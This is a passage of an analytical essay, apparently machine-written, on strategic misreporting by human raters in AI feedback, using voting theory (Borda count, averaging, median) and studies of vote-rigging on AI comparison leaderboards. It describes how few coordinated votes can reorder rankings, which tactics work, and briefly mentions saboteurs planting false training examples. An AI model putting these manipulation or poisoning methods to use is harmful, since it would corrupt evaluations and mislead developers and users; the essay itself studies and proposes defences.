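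Outsiders can't judge whether a filter is fair without knowing what it removes and what the ratings are for. Discarding raters who disagree with the company's researchers makes sense if the raters' job is to apply the company's standards. But if the company claims that its raters represent the public, the same filter removes the people whose views the company most needs. Coyne warns that a company could shift responsibility onto its raters while its staff control the result.

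A filter that looks technical can also change the outcome. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters reversed some majority judgments of harm, and that consistent raters tend to judge content as more harmful. A developer who keeps only consistent raters will therefore get stricter judgments. The raters' demographics and ideology explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a published profile of the raters would not have revealed this effect.

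A secret rule also lets the developer try several filters on the same ratings and keep the one that produces the model it likes best, without anyone outside knowing. Election officials shouldn't have this freedom, and Holliday and Pacuit insist that the committee chair choose the voting method before seeing the ballots, so that the chair can't pick whichever method elects the chair's favourite.

Holliday and Pacuit suggest telling voters afterwards which method the officials used, which would explain the result without helping anyone manipulate it. That works for a committee that votes once. If a developer disclosed the rule it used for one model, raters could use that knowledge to influence the next one, unless the developer changed the rule each time.

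A developer could still disclose much more than companies do now without making exaggeration safe. It could publish the raters' role and the general method, and keep only the exact cut-off private. It could also record the cut-off with an outside auditor before collecting any ratings, so that it could not choose the cut-off to suit the result. The cut-off would then be the only thing insiders knew that other raters did not.

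## Whether ignorance of other people's reports makes misreporting worse

Voters considering a tactical ballot can look at the polls, but a rater comparing two AI answers usually doesn't learn what other raters chose. This ignorance might protect developers, because raters are less tempted to misreport when doing so could backfire. But it might also remove the benefit of strategic voting found in some earlier studies, where voters gained by responding to one another.

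### Why no lie is safe for a voter who knows nothing

Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, describe a voter's knowledge as the set of all combinations of other people's ballots that the voter can't rule out. In their definition, a dominating manipulation is a lie that never does worse than honesty for any combination in the set and does better for at least one. It is like the safe manipulation described earlier, except that the voter is unsure about the other ballots instead of the rule.

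The set contains a single combination for a voter who knows every ballot and every possible combination for a voter who knows nothing. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that the first voter can sometimes profit by lying. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia prove that the second never has a dominating manipulation under the Borda count, or under any rule that elects the option that beats every other head to head whenever such an option exists. The same is true of every scoring rule if there are at least 6(m − 2) other voters, where m is the number of options, which comes to 12 other voters when there are four options.

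The earlier Borda example shows why. A voter who ranked the options B, A, C, D got B elected by moving A to the bottom, which worked because the other two voters both ranked them A, B, C, D. Suppose one of the others instead ranks them A, C, D, B and the other C, A, D, B. If the voter is honest, A beats C by 7 points to 6. If the voter tells the same lie, C wins with 7 points, and the voter gets their third choice instead of their second. A voter who doesn't know which situation they are in can't be sure that the lie won't leave them worse off.

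Under most rules, a voter who learns only which option is currently winning still has no safe lie, but one who learns the scores often does. For example, a plurality voter who can see that their favourite is too far behind to win cannot do worse by switching to a front-runner. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia found that hiding even a small part of the ballots makes a safe lie computationally hard to find under most of the rules they studied. For the Borda count, it is hard even if the voter is missing at most four pairwise comparisons from each ballot. According to *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016), this protection depends on how one defines manipulation, because it is usually easy to find a ballot that elects a chosen candidate whatever the missing comparisons turn out to be.

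The same test applies to ratings. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves a 3 but reports 0 to pull the average down. If the other two raters both report 0, the lie lowers the average from 1 to 0, which is further from 3. Any lie could therefore backfire on a rater who knows nothing about the others' reports, even when the developer takes a plain average.

But under this test, one bad case outweighs any number of good ones. Suppose the rater thinks each of the other two ratings is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. An honest report of 3 then leaves the final average 1.57 points from 3, on average, while a report of 0 leaves it 1.14 points away. Anyone whose opinion is well below the middle of the scale can expect other people to pull the average up, so exaggerating is likely to help them even if they don't know the other ratings.

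### Neural networks that learned to vote strategically

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how much voters gain from such gambles. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, of 26 sizes, to cast the ballot that would benefit one voter most while everyone else voted sincerely. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received the voter's own preferences and one piece of information about the election, much like a poll result: the number of first choices for each candidate, the order of the candidates by first choices, the candidates who would win if everyone voted sincerely, or the candidate a majority preferred in each pair, with or without the size of the majority. They then compared each network's average gain with that of an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot.

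The Borda count and plurality were easy to manipulate with limited information. Large enough networks that knew only which candidate won each head-to-head contest learned to gain by misreporting under all eight voting methods in two of the three models of voters' preferences. Knowing the size of each majority helped much only against the Borda count and Black's method, which falls back on the Borda count when no candidate beats all the others. Knowing how many first choices each candidate received helped little. In six-candidate elections, it let networks gain under plurality and, at best, barely under the Borda count.

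The networks gained little under instant runoff, a version of the Hare method, even though it is more manipulable than some of the other methods for someone who knows every ballot. Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest, and Split Cycle, which ignores the narrowest win in every circle of majorities, were the least manipulable overall. When voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks couldn't profit under either method.

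These results also show that a network can gain from misreporting even when it has no safe lie. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia found that most rules offer no safe lie to a voter who knows only the winner. Networks with only that information still gained between 30% and 40% of what the ideal manipulator gained under instant runoff. Networks also learned to gain from misreporting under the Nanson method, although working out how to elect a chosen candidate under that method is computationally hard when the number of candidates can grow.

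For AI training, the result for the Borda count matters most, because a reward model fitted to enough comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores. A rater also has some of the most useful kind of information, since people often have a fair idea of which of two answers most others would prefer. But the networks always received accurate information, whereas a rater may be wrong about what others prefer. The networks also captured a smaller share of the ideal manipulator's gain as the number of candidates rose from three to six, and a reward model ranks an unlimited number of answers. Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when everyone is strategic, and whether the networks' misreports would help or harm the other voters.

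### Three raters who guess about one another

The example with three raters, who believe an answer deserves a 3, a 6 and a 6, shows what can happen when everyone is strategic and the developer averages the reports. Let the group's loss be the total distance between the result and the three ratings they believe in:

| Reports | Average | Distance from 3 | Distance from 6, for each of the other two | Total loss |
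|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest: 3, 6, 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Only the low rater lies: 0, 6, 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Everyone lies and guesses well: 0, 9, 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Everyone lies, and two guess badly: 0, 10, 10 | 6.67 | 3.67 | 0.67 | 5 |

In the last row, each of the two raters who want a 6 expects the low rater to report 0 and the other to report 6 honestly. Those two reports add up to 6, so each would need to report 12 to get an average of 6, and chooses 10, the highest rating allowed. The average ends up above 6 because each expected the other to report 6 rather than 10.

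The raters don't need to know each other's individual reports, only the total. If both raters who want a 6 assume that everyone else is honest, each expects the others' reports to add up to 9 and so reports 9. Each is wrong about both of the other raters, but the errors cancel and the average is 6. There is little room for error, though, because if both report half a point too much, the total loss is 4, the same as when everyone is honest.

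The benefit of well-informed lying also depends on how one measures loss. If loss is the sum of squared distances, which gives large disappointments more weight, honesty gives a loss of 6 and the well-informed lies give 9. The lies reduce the total distance only because they move the average to the median, which always minimizes total distance. A developer who used the median would get an outcome of 6 from honest reports, without the raters having to guess anything.

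*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) gives a formula for the average that results when informed raters report strategically. With three raters on a scale from 0 to 10, it is the median of their three ideal ratings and the two numbers that divide the scale into thirds. Here the ideal ratings are 3, 6 and 6, so the result is the median of 3, 3.33, 6, 6 and 6.67, which is 6. No group of raters can then do better by changing their reports together.

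They also report that in a large population, the result approaches the same value whether or not people know each other's preferences. This seems to make ignorance unimportant, since each person in a large group needs to know only whether the average will be above or below their own ideal. But models of this kind usually assume that people know how opinions are distributed in the population, even if they don't know who holds which opinion, and raters may not know the distribution.

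In the earlier example where 60% of raters want a 3 and 40% want a 7, honest reports produce a result that is on average 1.92 points from a rater's ideal. If all raters exaggerate in the direction that pulls the average toward their own ideal, the distance falls slightly to 1.8. Now suppose the 60% wrongly believe that most other people want a rating near 0. They report 10 to pull the average up, and so do the 40%. The result is 10, and the average distance rises to 5.4. One rater's wrong guess hardly affects the result in a large group, but a wrong belief shared by most raters affects it as much as a deliberate campaign would.

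Raters have a rough substitute for a poll, because they can see how the current model behaves. A rater who finds it too cautious can guess which way to skew their ratings. But the model's behaviour also reflects older ratings and training signals that don't come from raters, so it is a poor guide to what other raters are reporting now.

Laboratory experiments with averages have had mixed results. Renault and Trannoy describe one by Marchese and Montefiori in which people didn't misreport strongly, and the outcome fell between the honest one and the strategic one. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, had groups of five make decisions under a plain average, an average without the highest and lowest reports, and the median. People exaggerated to roughly the same extent under both averages, and became more sincere only under the median. But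 Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, shows that when people hold private information, averaging can serve the group better than the median if the designer carefully chooses which reports to allow.

### Polls and coordination

Election polls show voters whether a lie will work, and they also lead many voters to the same strategy. *Representing the Insincere* (2018) studies rules for electing a committee that represents groups of voters in proportion to their size. Under the rule it proposes, strategic voters can settle on ballots that produce a proportional result, even if some of the ballots are insincere. They can also settle on ballots that produce a disproportionate result, and no rule of the type it considers prevents this. Pre-election polls can steer voters toward the proportional outcomes.

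Without a shared poll, voters coordinate less. *On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (Myatt, 2007) models a plurality election in which a group of voters can defeat a disliked option only by uniting behind one of two challengers. Each voter must infer from private signals which challenger has more support. In the only equilibrium, few vote strategically and the group doesn't fully unite, partly because each voter has less reason to vote strategically when others already do. Raters who dislike a chatbot's habit but disagree about what should replace it have a similar problem and even less information.

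### Whether uncoordinated lies cancel

Lies in opposite directions cancel out in an average only if both sides exaggerate equally. On a scale from 0 to 10, if half the raters want a 3 and half want a 7, the average is 5 whether they are all honest or all report the nearer end of the scale. If only the raters who want a 3 exaggerate, the average is 3.5.

Comparisons and ranked ballots can go badly wrong even when all sides lie equally. Suppose nine people rank four answers. Three rank them A, B, C, D, three rank them B, C, A, D, and three rank them C, A, B, D. Under the Borda count, A, B and C tie, so each group is tempted to break the tie by moving D to second place, above both rivals of its favourite. If all three groups do this, D wins with 18 points to 12 for each of the others, though everyone likes it least.

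| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Only A's supporters lie | 18 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Everyone lies | 12 | 12 | 12 | 18 |

If only one group lies, it gets its favourite answer, but if all three lie, the answer that everyone likes least, D, wins easily. A reward model fitted to every pairwise comparison would also score D highest, since D would win two-thirds of its comparisons. At a high β, the trained model would then almost always give D.

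*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann et al., 2026) cites evidence that such tactics occur in real elections. In Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections, political scientists have documented strategic voting that worked. In Nauru, where a first place is worth 1 point, a second 1/2, a third 1/3, and so on, voters use the same tactics with far less success. If everyone lied in the example above, Nauru's rule would give D 4.5 points and each of the others 4.75, so D would lose.

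### Groups that share information

People who talk to each other can avoid some of these mistakes. If the two raters who want a 6 had talked, they would not both report 10, and they would have to guess only what the low rater would do. In the example with nine people, no single voter can stop D from winning by switching back to an honest ballot, because D would still have 16 points. If all three of A's supporters saw the tally and switched back together, D would drop to 12 and lose to B and C, which would have 15 each.

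Organized groups can also use their knowledge at other people's expense, because members know how many of them there are and what each will report, while everyone else has to guess. They can agree to target a subject that few other people have rated. If one side of an issue is organized and everyone else rates honestly, the result is like the average of 3.5 above.

### Vote-rigging on comparison sites

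Public sites that compare AI models show how much coordination it takes to change a ranking. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes a ranking that companies use in their marketing.

The evidence comes from simulations with past votes, not from real campaigns. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that about a thousand votes could change the site's ranking if it had no defences. They worked with the site's developers, who at the time knew of no attempt to rig the ranking. In one simulation, moving the second-placed model to first place took 696 votes, about 3.5% of the 20,000 it already had. Because the site pairs models at random, a manipulator would have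 needed about 45,000 visits to cast those 696 votes.

A model's rank can also depend on votes between other models. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated manipulation on top of about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of dishonest votes could improve a model's rank, including votes in comparisons where that model didn't appear. The same weakness let a rater in an earlier example help B by voting for C and D over A. Fleisig and colleagues trace it to the Borda count. In their simulations on a smaller set of about 100,000 votes, gaining two or three places usually took less than 2% of the votes.

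A few votes can matter because rankings are often nearly tied. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model ranked first by removing 2 of 57,477 ratings. As noted earlier, near-ties matter in training too.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes in the dataset. In the experiments described earlier, where saboteurs planted false claims, a fairly constant number of false examples was enough. The difference makes sense because every vote on a comparison site affects the same ranking, whereas hardly anyone else had rated the saboteurs' imaginary animals.

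These sites differ from AI training because they publish their results. Anyone trying to rig the ranking can see how close the models' scores are and whether the rigging is working, and can use the ranking to make their other votes look ordinary. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly inaccurate scores, so that people who copy the published ranking stand out from people who judge the answers themselves. More inaccuracy exposes more manipulators but also makes the ranking less useful to everyone else.

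People who try to influence a chatbot through ratings have no such ranking to consult. They must also coordinate many voters if the developer verifies accounts and limits how much each can contribute. Fleisig and colleagues recommend verified accounts partly for this reason, but they warn that dishonest votes are hard to detect when a group spreads them among its members or when each person lies only some of the time. Some manipulation involves no false votes, so a developer who looked for insincere ratings would miss it. In their simulations, a model rose from 33rd place to 18th when voters wrote their prompts in a language it handled well and then voted as past users had.
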